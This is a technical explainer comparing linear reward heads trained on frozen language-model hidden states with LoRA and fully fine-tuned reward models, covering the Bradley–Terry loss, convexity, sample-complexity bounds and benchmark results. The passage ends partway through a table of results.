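# Linear reward heads on frozen language models compared with fully fine-tuned reward models

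## How a language model becomes a reward model, and which weights are trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use that number in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number is the reward, and training adjusts the language model to increase it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model produces n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Both methods use a reward model because human judges are too slow and too expensive to grade every response.

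Almost all reward models for text begin as language models. They differ in how much of the language model developers retrain. Developers can freeze all the existing weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and fit a few thousand new ones on top, or they can let billions of weights change. The first option takes much less compute to train. Whether it is good enough depends on whether a network trained only to predict text already represents what people prefer or has to learn it from preference data.

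### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then revises every vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Normally, a final output layer converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The rest of the model, a transformer, is called the backbone, and the vectors it produces are called hidden states or embeddings.

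A reward model keeps the backbone and has a reward head in place of the output layer. The default recipe, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for current practice, takes the hidden state of the last token and passes it through a linear layer. The last token is the natural choice because its hidden state is the only one that the whole text has influenced. With x for the prompt, y for the response and h(x, y) for that hidden state, the score is

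r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here w is a vector with one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If hidden states had three numbers instead of 4,096, a head w = (0.5, −1, 2) would give the state (1.0, 0.3, 0.5) a score of 0.5 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.2, and the state (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.4.

Some linear heads take their input from more than one hidden state. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, averages the hidden states of up to 384 tokens. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, concatenate vectors from six layers, which gives the head 49,152 inputs for an 8-billion-parameter model.

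The standard design goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues. They took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and hidden states of 1,280 numbers, added a randomly initialized linear layer on its final embedding, and trained the result on human choices among four candidate texts. They started from a language model because a reward model "needs to understand language". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the design but used larger models and comparisons between two summaries. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI removed the output layer of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and had the network output a single score. All of these projects trained the backbone along with the head, so freezing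 the backbone is a departure from the original design.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. In early experiments Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent grades on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful. A training example is therefore a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

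P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the annotator preferred the response that scored 1.2 in the toy example above, the score difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of that choice is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator preferred the other response, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.31 and the loss is about 1.17. Two equal scores give a loss of log 2, or 0.693 (the similarity to the 0.69 probability is a coincidence).

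The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result, and a score has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the finished model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

With a linear head, the difference between the scores is w · (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two hidden states. Kirin concludes from this that a probe on the difference between two responses is the same kind of function as a probe that scores each response and subtracts. If the backbone is frozen, training the head amounts to logistic regression on a fixed list of vectors. This is an easy problem because the loss is convex in w, so every local minimum is a global minimum. One training step moves w in the direction h⁺ − h⁻, in proportion to the prediction error (here 1 − 0.69 = 0.31). With a step size of 1, the toy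 head becomes roughly (0.62, −1.06, 2.06) and the probability rises from 0.69 to 0.71.

Full fine-tuning minimizes the same loss, but the gradient also passes through the head and updates the backbone, changing how it computes h. Fine-tuning can therefore change what information the hidden state contains, while a linear head on a frozen backbone can only reweight what is already there.

### The ladder of training regimes

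Several arrangements fall between training only the linear head and training every weight. The table shows how many weights preference training changes in a model with Llama 3 8B's shape.

| Regime | What trains on preference data | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a frozen pretrained backbone | w | 4,096 |
| Nonlinear head on a frozen pretrained backbone | two small layers with 1,024 units between them | about 4.2 million |
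| Linear head on a frozen reward-trained backbone | w, after an earlier round of fine-tuning | 4,096 in the last stage |
| LoRA, rank 16, with a linear head | small matrices added to every layer, and w | about 42 million |
| Partly frozen backbone | the top layer, and w | about 218 million |
| Full fine-tuning | the whole backbone, and w | about 7.5 billion |
| Random initialization | the same weights, without pretraining | about 7.5 billion |

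*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 8.03 billion parameters and a 128,256-token vocabulary for the Llama 3.1 version. The last two figures use these numbers and subtract about 525 million parameters for the discarded output layer. A linear head adds one weight for every 1.8 million in the backbone.

Kirin froze every weight of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, and trained only a linear probe on 32,000 human comparisons. The probe picked the preferred response in 61.5% of held-out pairs, where chance is 50%. A small nonlinear network trained on the same pairs reached 64.9%, although about one point of that gain came from compressing the hidden states first. The choice of head alone can therefore change a frozen model's accuracy by a few points. Nonlinear heads are also used in working pipelines. The reward model in *OR Else*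 (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, has a head of about a million weights on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. Its accuracy was only 60–61%, even on the pairs it was trained on.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction, so that the layer uses W + BA, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes. Only the long, thin matrices B and A are trained. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W at rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) shows the usual arrangement, in which the adapter and a linear scoring layer are trained together on the Bradley–Terry loss.

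In reports of experiments, "fine-tuned" does not always mean full fine-tuning. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compare a frozen backbone under a nonlinear head with a trained baseline. In their main experiments, that baseline is a LoRA model of rank 32, so the comparison does not test full fine-tuning.

Random initialization is useful as a control, not as a practical way to build a reward model. The accuracy of a network with the same architecture but no pretraining shows how much the preference data and architecture contribute on their own. Only accuracy above that baseline can be attributed to pretraining.

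### Two meanings of "frozen"

Researchers use "frozen" for two kinds of backbone. The first is a pretrained model that nobody has trained as a reward model, though its developer may well have tuned it to be a chat assistant. Researchers fine-tune the second kind as a reward model, then freeze it and train new heads on it. ArmoRM, which has linear readouts for 19 attributes, and ProbeRM both use the second kind. To build ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen3, an open-weight model, with LoRA on 95,017 preference pairs and froze it. They then trained five linear heads on 9,400 of those pairs, using quality scores from two stronger language models. The paper's summary of its contributions mentions "five linear probes over one frozen prompt-response encoding", a phrase that leaves out the earlier fine-tuning on preference pairs.

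(LoRA papers add a further source of confusion when they call the base weights frozen. The added matrices change the hidden states, so a LoRA model is not a frozen readout in either sense.)

Results for a frozen pretrained backbone do not carry over to a backbone frozen after reward training, or vice versa. Bradley–Terry training shapes the last hidden state so that a linear head can extract preferences from it. A linear head's success on a reward-trained backbone is therefore roughly what one should expect, and it reveals little about what the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, poor results from a linear head on a pretrained backbone are not evidence against freezing a backbone after reward training.

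Wang and colleagues measured the gap by fitting the same five heads to an untouched Qwen3. At 4 billion parameters, accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 64.68% on the untouched model and 66.02% on the reward-trained one. At 8 billion, it was 66.00% and 68.06%. These gaps of about one to two points are smaller than the argument above might suggest. But the heads were trained on detailed scores from much stronger models, and a head trained on human choices alone may depend more on the backbone, so this evidence is not enough to treat the untouched and reward-trained backbones as interchangeable.

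### How researchers measure a reward model

The usual metric is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The size of the difference does not matter, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 count the same as scores of 0.41 and 0.40.

An in-distribution test uses pairs from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses pairs from a different source. Yang and colleagues trained on a large collection called Unified-Feedback and used 8,000 held-back pairs from it as the in-distribution test. Their out-of-distribution tests came from other collections, whose prompts and responses look different. The people judging the pairs can also differ from those who judged the training data. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers represented in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of new labelers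 69.6%.

Four datasets recur throughout this literature:

- HH-RLHF comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and consists of conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two assistant replies, in one part for helpfulness and in the other for harmlessness.
- For RewardBench, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled prompts in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, each with one response that people had verified as better than the other.
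- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 mostly new prompts and usually hides one correct response among three wrong ones, so that guessing earns 25% and models score about 20 points lower than on the original.
- In RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, mostly took the good and the bad response from the same strong model, made the errors subtle, and produced each response in three styles, so that the hard comparisons set a plain correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one.

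Accuracies on different datasets are not comparable. With a single training recipe, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports 70.2% on HH-RLHF and 92.3% on a dataset from the company Argilla. Much of the difference is probably label noise. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older human-preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agree only about 63% of the time, but a reward model trained to predict the crowdworkers can exceed that figure, as the 70.2% shows. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) therefore underestimates the ceiling when it suggests, based on the 63% agreement, that its linear probes are close to the limit at 60–62%.

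Preference accuracy is also only a proxy for usefulness. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of linear heads on frozen vision-language models, found that a reward model with higher preference accuracy was not necessarily better at best-of-n selection.

### What depends on the choice

Freezing the backbone reduces the compute and memory needed for training. The developer runs the backbone over each response once, stores the hidden states, and fits the head to them. Wang and colleagues trained their head this way for up to 600 passes over their data. Fine-tuning has to run the backbone forwards and backwards on every pass. Even with LoRA, Yang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples, and about 94 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Full fine-tuning also takes far more memory, because Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two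 running averages for every weight it trains. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that adds some 15 billion numbers.

The saving mostly disappears once the reward model is in use, because each new response still has to pass through the whole backbone. ProbeRM at 8 billion parameters took 1,997 seconds to score its four benchmarks, while conventional reward models of about the same size took between 1,626 and 1,806 seconds. A shared backbone can, however, produce several scores in one pass.

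Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar experiments about whether a pretrained model's features are enough to predict human preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared linear probes on pretrained models with probes on versions later tuned on preferences, found gaps of under three points in most cases, and concluded that the pretrained model already holds the relevant information. Yang and colleagues found that their frozen classifier trailed the other methods and concluded that pretrained features alone are insufficient. Both could be right, because a hidden state can contain enough information about preferences to lift a linear head well above chance, yet lack much of what a fine-tuned backbone would provide or hold it in a form the head cannot easily use. The 2026 comparison cannot rule this out, because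 it used linear probes on both sets of models and did not include a reward model whose backbone was trained along with its head.

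## The case for training only a readout on frozen embeddings

Developers pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens, but they often have only a few thousand or tens of thousands of human comparisons for training a reward model, and those are noisy. If pretraining has already produced features that separate good responses from bad ones, it makes sense to freeze the model and use the comparisons to estimate as few parameters as possible.

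The case for training only a readout rests on two claims. The first, which can be proved mathematically, is that fitting weights to fixed features is an easy problem whose errors statisticians understand well. The second is that a pretrained model's features are good enough. Only experiments can settle that, and their results are more mixed.

### Reward learning as logistic regression

For the i-th comparison, let zᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻), so that a linear head's score difference is w · zᵢ. Since −log σ(t) equals log(1 + e^(−t)), the Bradley–Terry loss over n pairs becomes

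L(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−w · zᵢ))

This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the zᵢ as inputs and every label set to "yes".

The loss is convex because it never curves downward in any direction. Let pᵢ = σ(w · zᵢ), the predicted probability of the choice that the annotator made. The curvature of L along any direction v is

(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v · zᵢ)²

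Every factor is zero or positive, so the sum can't be negative, whatever the data.

In the toy example with three features, the difference vector was (0.4, −0.2, 0.2) and p was 0.69. Along the direction (1, 0, 0), the curvature is 0.69 × 0.31 × 0.16, or about 0.03. Along (1, 2, 0), it is zero because that direction is perpendicular to the difference vector, so the pair gives no information about how to move the weights in that direction. More pairs can provide information about the missing directions, but their difference vectors can span all d dimensions only if there are at least d pairs.

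When there are fewer pairs than features and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some w ranks every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. Scaling up that w brings the loss ever closer to zero, so the loss has no minimum. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a linear head can usually fit random labels perfectly until there are about twice as many pairs as features, which is 4,096 pairs for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights by adding a multiple of the squared length of w to the loss, which keeps the problem convex and makes the minimum finite and unique.

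The loss for a linear head on frozen embeddings is convex, so two laboratories that use the same embeddings, pairs and penalty will arrive at the same head, apart from rounding, whatever random seed they use. Full fine-tuning does not guarantee this, because its loss is not convex in the weights. Convexity guarantees the best linear head for the given features, but that head may still be poor if the features are poor.

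### How many comparisons a linear head needs

The statistical argument appears in its most developed form in work by Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They assume that the true reward is w* · h for some unknown w*, and that people choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities (their results also cover some similar models). They measure the error of an estimate ŵ as the average squared mistake in the score difference:

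(1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w*) · zᵢ)²

Earlier work had shown that the best achievable error in the worst case is of order d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many comparisons to reach the same error. Yao and colleagues also assume that only k of the d true weights are nonzero, and prove that the best achievable error then falls to order (k/n) log(d/k). The factor k/n comes from estimating k weights, and the logarithm comes from having to find out which k they are.

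Llama-3.2-1B has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so with 3,200 comparisons, d/n is 0.64. If 154 features matter, the sparse rate is (154/3,200) × log(2,048/154), or about 0.12. Lowering d/n to 0.12 would take about 16,400 comparisons, roughly five times as many.

These figures hold only up to constants, which are large. In the paper's upper bound for the sparse case, the constant is about 1,280 when the weight vector and the feature differences have length at most 1, even though the error in that setting can never exceed 4. The formulas are useful for seeing how the error shrinks as data grows, but not for predicting specific accuracies.

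Practical methods also fall short of the best rate. The estimator that attains the sparse rate has to try every possible set of k features, which is computationally infeasible for 154 out of 2,048. The usual substitute is an l1 penalty, which adds β times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. It keeps the problem convex and sets many weights to exactly zero. With β shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, Yao and colleagues prove an error of order √(k log d / n), which improves to (k/n) log d if the features are not too strongly correlated. In the worked example, these come to about 0.61 and 0.37, compared with 0.64 without sparsity. The guarantee therefore improves substantially only if the features meet the correlation condition, and it is not clear that the hidden states of a language model do.

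The case for frozen embeddings depends most on the assumption that the true reward is linear in the features. If it isn't, some error remains however many comparisons the developer collects. Yao and colleagues say they hold the feature map fixed for simplicity. Their error measure also averages over the training pairs, so a low value does not by itself guarantee good scores on new kinds of prompts.

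They then tested the penalty on real preferences by freezing Llama-3.2-1B and training only a linear head on subsets of two datasets. One was rm-static, a set of 76,300 pairs derived from Anthropic's human-preference data, and the other was SHP, a Stanford dataset in which people wrote the responses. They set β to 0.5/√n without tuning it and repeated each run five times. The l1 penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3 percentage points. On rm-static, the penalized head kept about 4.5% of the 2,048 features (roughly 92) with 800 pairs and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. On SHP the shares were 4.2% and 7.2%. The head keeps more features at 3,200 pairs partly because the penalty is half as strong as at 800, which is a reason for some caution about reading 154 as the true k.

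Yao and colleagues also trained whole networks, with and without the same penalty on the last layer:

| Model, fully fine-tuned | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, l1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The penalty adds only 0.8 to 1.3 points here, and even that slightly overstates the gain, since the l1 columns show results for the β with the highest average test accuracy. A smaller gain is to be expected because fine-tuning can adapt the features to the head.

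The paper plots the frozen models' accuracies against the number of training pairs but does not state the values, so it gives no exact gap between the frozen and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Linear probes on other models offer a rough comparison. They reached 60–62% on HH-RLHF, the source of rm-static, which is about the level of a fully fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a tiny model, and some five points below the fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The test pairs and amounts of training data differ, so this comparison does not measure the accuracy lost by freezing, but it makes a loss of zero on this kind of data hard to believe.

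### What stored embeddings make possible

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, make the practical case. They argue that most research on reward models should use stored embeddings as its input, because training language models has become too slow and unstable for careful comparison. They timed four reward models, each training on 10,000 samples and then scoring 4,000:

| Reward model | CPU | Tesla V100 GPU |
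|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) on embeddings | 8 seconds | not reported |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma-2B with LoRA, rank 8 | not reported | 4,755 seconds |

On the same GPU, the LoRA model took 144 times as long as the small network. The embedding models' times exclude the pass through Gemma-2B that produces the embeddings, which the workflow treats as data preparation. That omission matters for a single reward model, but researchers who try many variants run the pass only once. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in less than a day on one CPU server to check earlier claims that averaging several reward models helps. They varied the label noise and the number of comparisons and repeated every setting five times. Scoring a million stored embeddings takes about a minute. They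 estimate that conventional reward models could take over 100 GPU hours to score the responses for one such test (500 for each of 2,000 prompts, from three language models on two tasks).

Their heads are not linear, so the convexity argument does not strictly apply. They still report that results varied much less between runs than with fine-tuned language models.

Sun and colleagues also compared how well the two kinds of model rank responses. Three language models answered prompts from HH-RLHF, and an existing reward model labeled the responses in place of human annotators. The researchers made 5% to 45% of these labels wrong and varied the number of labeled pairs from 500 to 10,000. The embedding models beat GPT-2 in every condition. The comparison with Gemma-2B under LoRA is more informative, because Gemma-2B also supplied the embeddings. The embedding models matched or beat the LoRA model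 when labels were few or noisy, and performed about as well on the harmlessness prompts. They fell behind on the helpfulness prompts, and the LoRA model gained more as labels became cleaner and more numerous.

This pattern fits the statistical argument fairly well. When data is poor, most of the error comes from estimating weights, so having fewer weights helps, but as the data improves, the fixed features begin to limit performance. Sun and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can do better when it has "rich and clear annotation signals", and that cheaper computing may make their proposal obsolete. The labels came from another reward model, however, so the test measures how well each method imitates that model and only indirectly how well it predicts people's preferences.

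There is also a possible saving after training. If the head reads the hidden states of the same model that wrote the response, those states already exist. A company could then score responses at almost no extra cost. (In the experiments, Gemma-2B also embedded text from Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B, and those responses did need a second pass.)

### A linear model that beat a fine-tuned one

An appendix to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reports a linear reward model outperforming a fully fine-tuned one. The paper introduces DPPrefSyn, which generates artificial preference data from private comparisons while strictly limiting what the result can reveal about any one of them. DPPrefSyn relies on linear reward models, and to justify that choice, Gao and Yang compared a linear model with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic's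 HH-RLHF data. The linear model scored the right response higher in 66% of test pairs, compared with 62% for GPT-2.

The result depends heavily on the encoder, but the appendix doesn't name the one behind the 66%, or give the size of the GPT-2 model. The method's default encoder is bge-large-en-v1.5, a sentence-embedding model from 2023 that turns a text into 1,024 numbers. If Gao and Yang used it here too, as seems likely, they compared a modern encoder, trained specifically to represent the meaning of whole texts, with a language model from 2019. The better encoder could easily account for four points. The paper doesn't compare a fine-tuned bge-large with a linear head on its frozen output, which would be an informative test. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points if the test used 1,000 HH-RLHF examples, as the paper does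 elsewhere.

The comparison does support using frozen embeddings, because it shows that a developer with limited resources may do better by training a linear head on a good recent encoder than by fully training an old or small language model. Sun and colleagues' results against GPT-2 support the same conclusion, with the same difference in backbones.

DPPrefSyn also shows why the number of features matters. Gao and Yang group the comparisons by their difference vectors, so that comparisons from people with similar tastes tend to fall into the same group, and fit a separate linear head to each group. Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons per head, so they first compress the 1,024 features to 20, which cuts d/n by a factor of about 50. They do this with a privacy-preserving form of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. With the default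 of five groups, the reward model has 100 trained weights. Without the compression, language models trained on the resulting data performed worse.

In a test of the grouping with simulated annotators, half preferred answers for schoolchildren and half preferred answers for PhD students. Clustering the difference vectors separated the two groups almost completely, with 95.6% of one cluster and 93.1% of the other coming from a single group. At least for a contrast this stark, the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one reflects the annotator's preference without any training of the encoder.

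### Reading the generator's own hidden states

A more ambitious version takes its input from every layer of the model that is solving the task. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt 3,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They averaged the model's hidden states over each solution, compressed each average to 50 numbers, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. Its accuracy on held-out problems was around 80% at every layer, so the hidden states evidently contain a good deal of information about whether the solution is correct.

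Their reward model, SWIFT, gives every token a reward and a weight. For token t, it joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector hₜ. One linear map turns hₜ into a token reward rₜ, and another, followed by a sigmoid, turns it into a gate gₜ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole response is the weighted average

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

Training changes only the two linear maps, while the language model stays fixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers plus the initial embedding and 4,096 numbers in each, that makes about 270,000 weights. (The gates multiply the rewards and also appear in the denominator, so the training loss is not convex even though both maps are linear.)

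For each task, Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions with eight solutions each, labeled correct or incorrect. On MATH, a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B was correct 47.2% of the time. Using SWIFT to choose the best of 64 answers raised this to 62.6%. Two conventional reward models raised it less. Skywork-Reward, which has 8 billion parameters, reached 53.4%, and Eurus-7B reached 50.2% even after Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned it with LoRA on the same solutions as SWIFT.

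SWIFT's lead was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it averaged 89.0% and the fine-tuned Eurus averaged 88.4%. Eurus was slightly ahead there for Llama-3.1-8B with 16 or 64 answers. SWIFT also averaged about 3 to 8 points higher than Eurus on multiple-choice algebra, code comprehension and a test of common sense.

This is strong evidence that small readouts can be useful, but weaker evidence for freezing itself. SWIFT uses the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, while Eurus receives only the text, so part of SWIFT's advantage may come from the extra information. The Eurus baseline was also trained with rank-4 LoRA, which is much more limited than full fine-tuning. A cleaner test would fine-tune the generator's own backbone as a reward model on the same labels. Correctness is also an easier target than preference, since a mathematical answer is right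 or wrong regardless of annotators' tastes.

SWIFT also has to be trained separately for each language model, because a head trained on one model's hidden states doesn't work on another's. Retraining takes little compute, though, and could take even less. For Llama-3.1-8B on three mathematics datasets, a version that read only four layers averaged 74.5%, compared with 74.6% for a version that read all of them.

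### Heads on sparse features

The number of features a reward head needs depends on the coordinates used for the hidden states. Rotating all the hidden states would leave the best unpenalized head just as accurate, but a head with 154 nonzero weights could then need all 2,048. The individual entries of a hidden state are not necessarily the right units, and interpretability researchers have looked for better ones with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often recognize what a direction responds to, such as computer code or offensive language.

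Two reward models build on these dictionaries, but only one is a frozen readout. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present SARM in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They first train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of general text. They then discard the upper half of the language model, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and attach a linear head to its output. Finally, they train the head and the entire lower half of the language model on 80,000 preference pairs, so only the encoder between them stays frozen.

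The largest version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a conventional Skywork model nearly twice its size scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score dropped to 68.4. The pretrained encoder clearly helped, but billions of weights beneath it were trained on preferences at the same time, so SARM's score isn't evidence that a frozen backbone is enough.

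SARM demonstrates a benefit of linear heads in general. The score is a sum of feature activations times weights, so a developer can look up which features raised or lowered it. For example, one feature that responded to harmful or illegal advice had a negative weight, and one tied to privacy and ethics had a positive weight. Changing the weight of a single safety feature raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and barely changed the scores of other responses. A linear head on frozen sparse features would allow the same edits.

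*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole language model fixed, along with a ready-made sparse autoencoder. The method counts how often each of the autoencoder's features is active on preferred and on rejected responses, and selects the 128 features most typical of each side. It then projects the last token's hidden state onto the directions of those 256 features and feeds the result to a small nonlinear head with 512 hidden units. Only the head is trained by gradient descent, though the preference labels also guide the choice of features.

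Liu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 pairs per task, with Gemma-2-9B-it as the backbone. The tasks were SafeRLHF and a red-teaming set, which both concern safety, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. SparseRM was more accurate than most of the LoRA-trained reward models they compared it with, and about level with the strongest. Their control experiments say more about where the signal comes from:

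| Input to the trained head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The sparse autoencoder added nothing to accuracy on held-out pairs, since a head on the ordinary hidden state did as well or slightly better. Even random directions lost only about one to three points. The information was so plentiful in the frozen states that it hardly mattered how the head read them. (The selected directions did have an advantage when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for another round of alignment, with gains of 0.3 to 1.2 points over the full hidden state.)

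Accuracies above 90% from 1,000 examples are the best results for a fully frozen backbone among these experiments, but the tasks suit this approach. In each task, the preferred response is the true one or the safe one, and representing truth and safety helps a network predict text. Ordinary human preferences also depend on tone, length, usefulness and personal taste, and annotators often disagree about which response is better. On a broad collection of such preferences, the frozen classifier that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than models whose backbones were trained.

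## The case for fine-tuning the whole transformer

A linear reward head on a frozen language model is limited by the features the model provides. Developers who fine-tune the whole transformer doubt that pretraining provides good enough features, because it trains the model to predict the next token, not to rank responses by how much people like them. If the two tasks require different features, the transformer's weights have to change. These developers also expect a linear head to stop improving early, because more comparisons add almost nothing once the data has determined its few weights, whereas a network with billions of trainable weights can keep learning. Yang and colleagues came to this view after their frozen model performed worse than the others.

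### Preferences that a linear head cannot read

A small example shows how a hidden state can contain everything needed to predict a preference and still defeat a linear head. Suppose the state has only two entries. Entry a is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Entry b is 1 if the response complies and −1 if it refuses. People prefer compliance with harmless requests and refusal of harmful ones. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so a cancels out, and the score difference depends only on the weight w_b that the head gives to b:

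w · (h⁺ − h⁻) = w_b (b⁺ − b⁻)

A correct ranking needs a positive w_b for harmless requests, where b⁺ − b⁻ is 2, and a negative w_b for harmful requests, where it is −2. A linear head has a single w_b, so it gets at least one kind of request wrong, however many comparisons it trains on.

A third entry, c = −ab, would solve the problem because it is 1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. Fine-tuning can create such a feature. If p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes h⁺ along (1 − p)w and h⁻ the opposite way. For the earlier toy head, with w = (0.5, −1, 2) and p = 0.69, the push on h⁺ is about (0.16, −0.31, 0.62). Backpropagation turns these pushes into weight changes in every layer. Because the same weights process every text, the pushes shared by many pairs add up, and those peculiar to one pair tend to cancel out.

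Chat models very likely already contain something like c, which would explain why frozen heads do so well on safety data. It is much less clear how many other things people care about have their own feature.

A nonlinear head could compute c from a and b without fine-tuning, but no head can recover information that is missing from the state it reads. The last token's state is mainly used to predict the next token, which after a finished answer is often just an end-of-turn marker. Pretraining therefore does little to make the network form a judgment of the whole answer in that state.

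Experiments with frozen vision-language models in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* give this idea some support. The last layer was never the best place for a linear head. In a 4-billion-parameter model, a head on the layer six below the top scored 5.8 points higher than a head on the last layer. That gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer using the same benchmark. On another benchmark the gain was 2.1 points. The result also suggests that a developer may recover part of the loss by moving the head to a different layer, which takes less compute than fine-tuning.

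### A readout that stops improving

According to the statistical theory of linear heads, estimation error scales with d/n, the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. With 2,048 features, d/n is about 0.26 for 8,000 comparisons, 0.05 for 40,000 and 0.005 for 400,000. At 400,000 comparisons, almost all the remaining error must come from the frozen features, so a frozen model's accuracy should flatten out as data grows, while a fine-tuned model's should keep rising.

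The most direct test of this on text is still the one Yang and colleagues ran in 2024. They used gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model from early that year, as the backbone and trained on 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. For one reward model they trained only a head on the frozen backbone, and for the other they trained a linear head together with LoRA matrices of rank 32. They tested both on 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two outside collections, HHH-Alignment (comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human votes on chatbots' answers).

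| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | LoRA | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | LoRA | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
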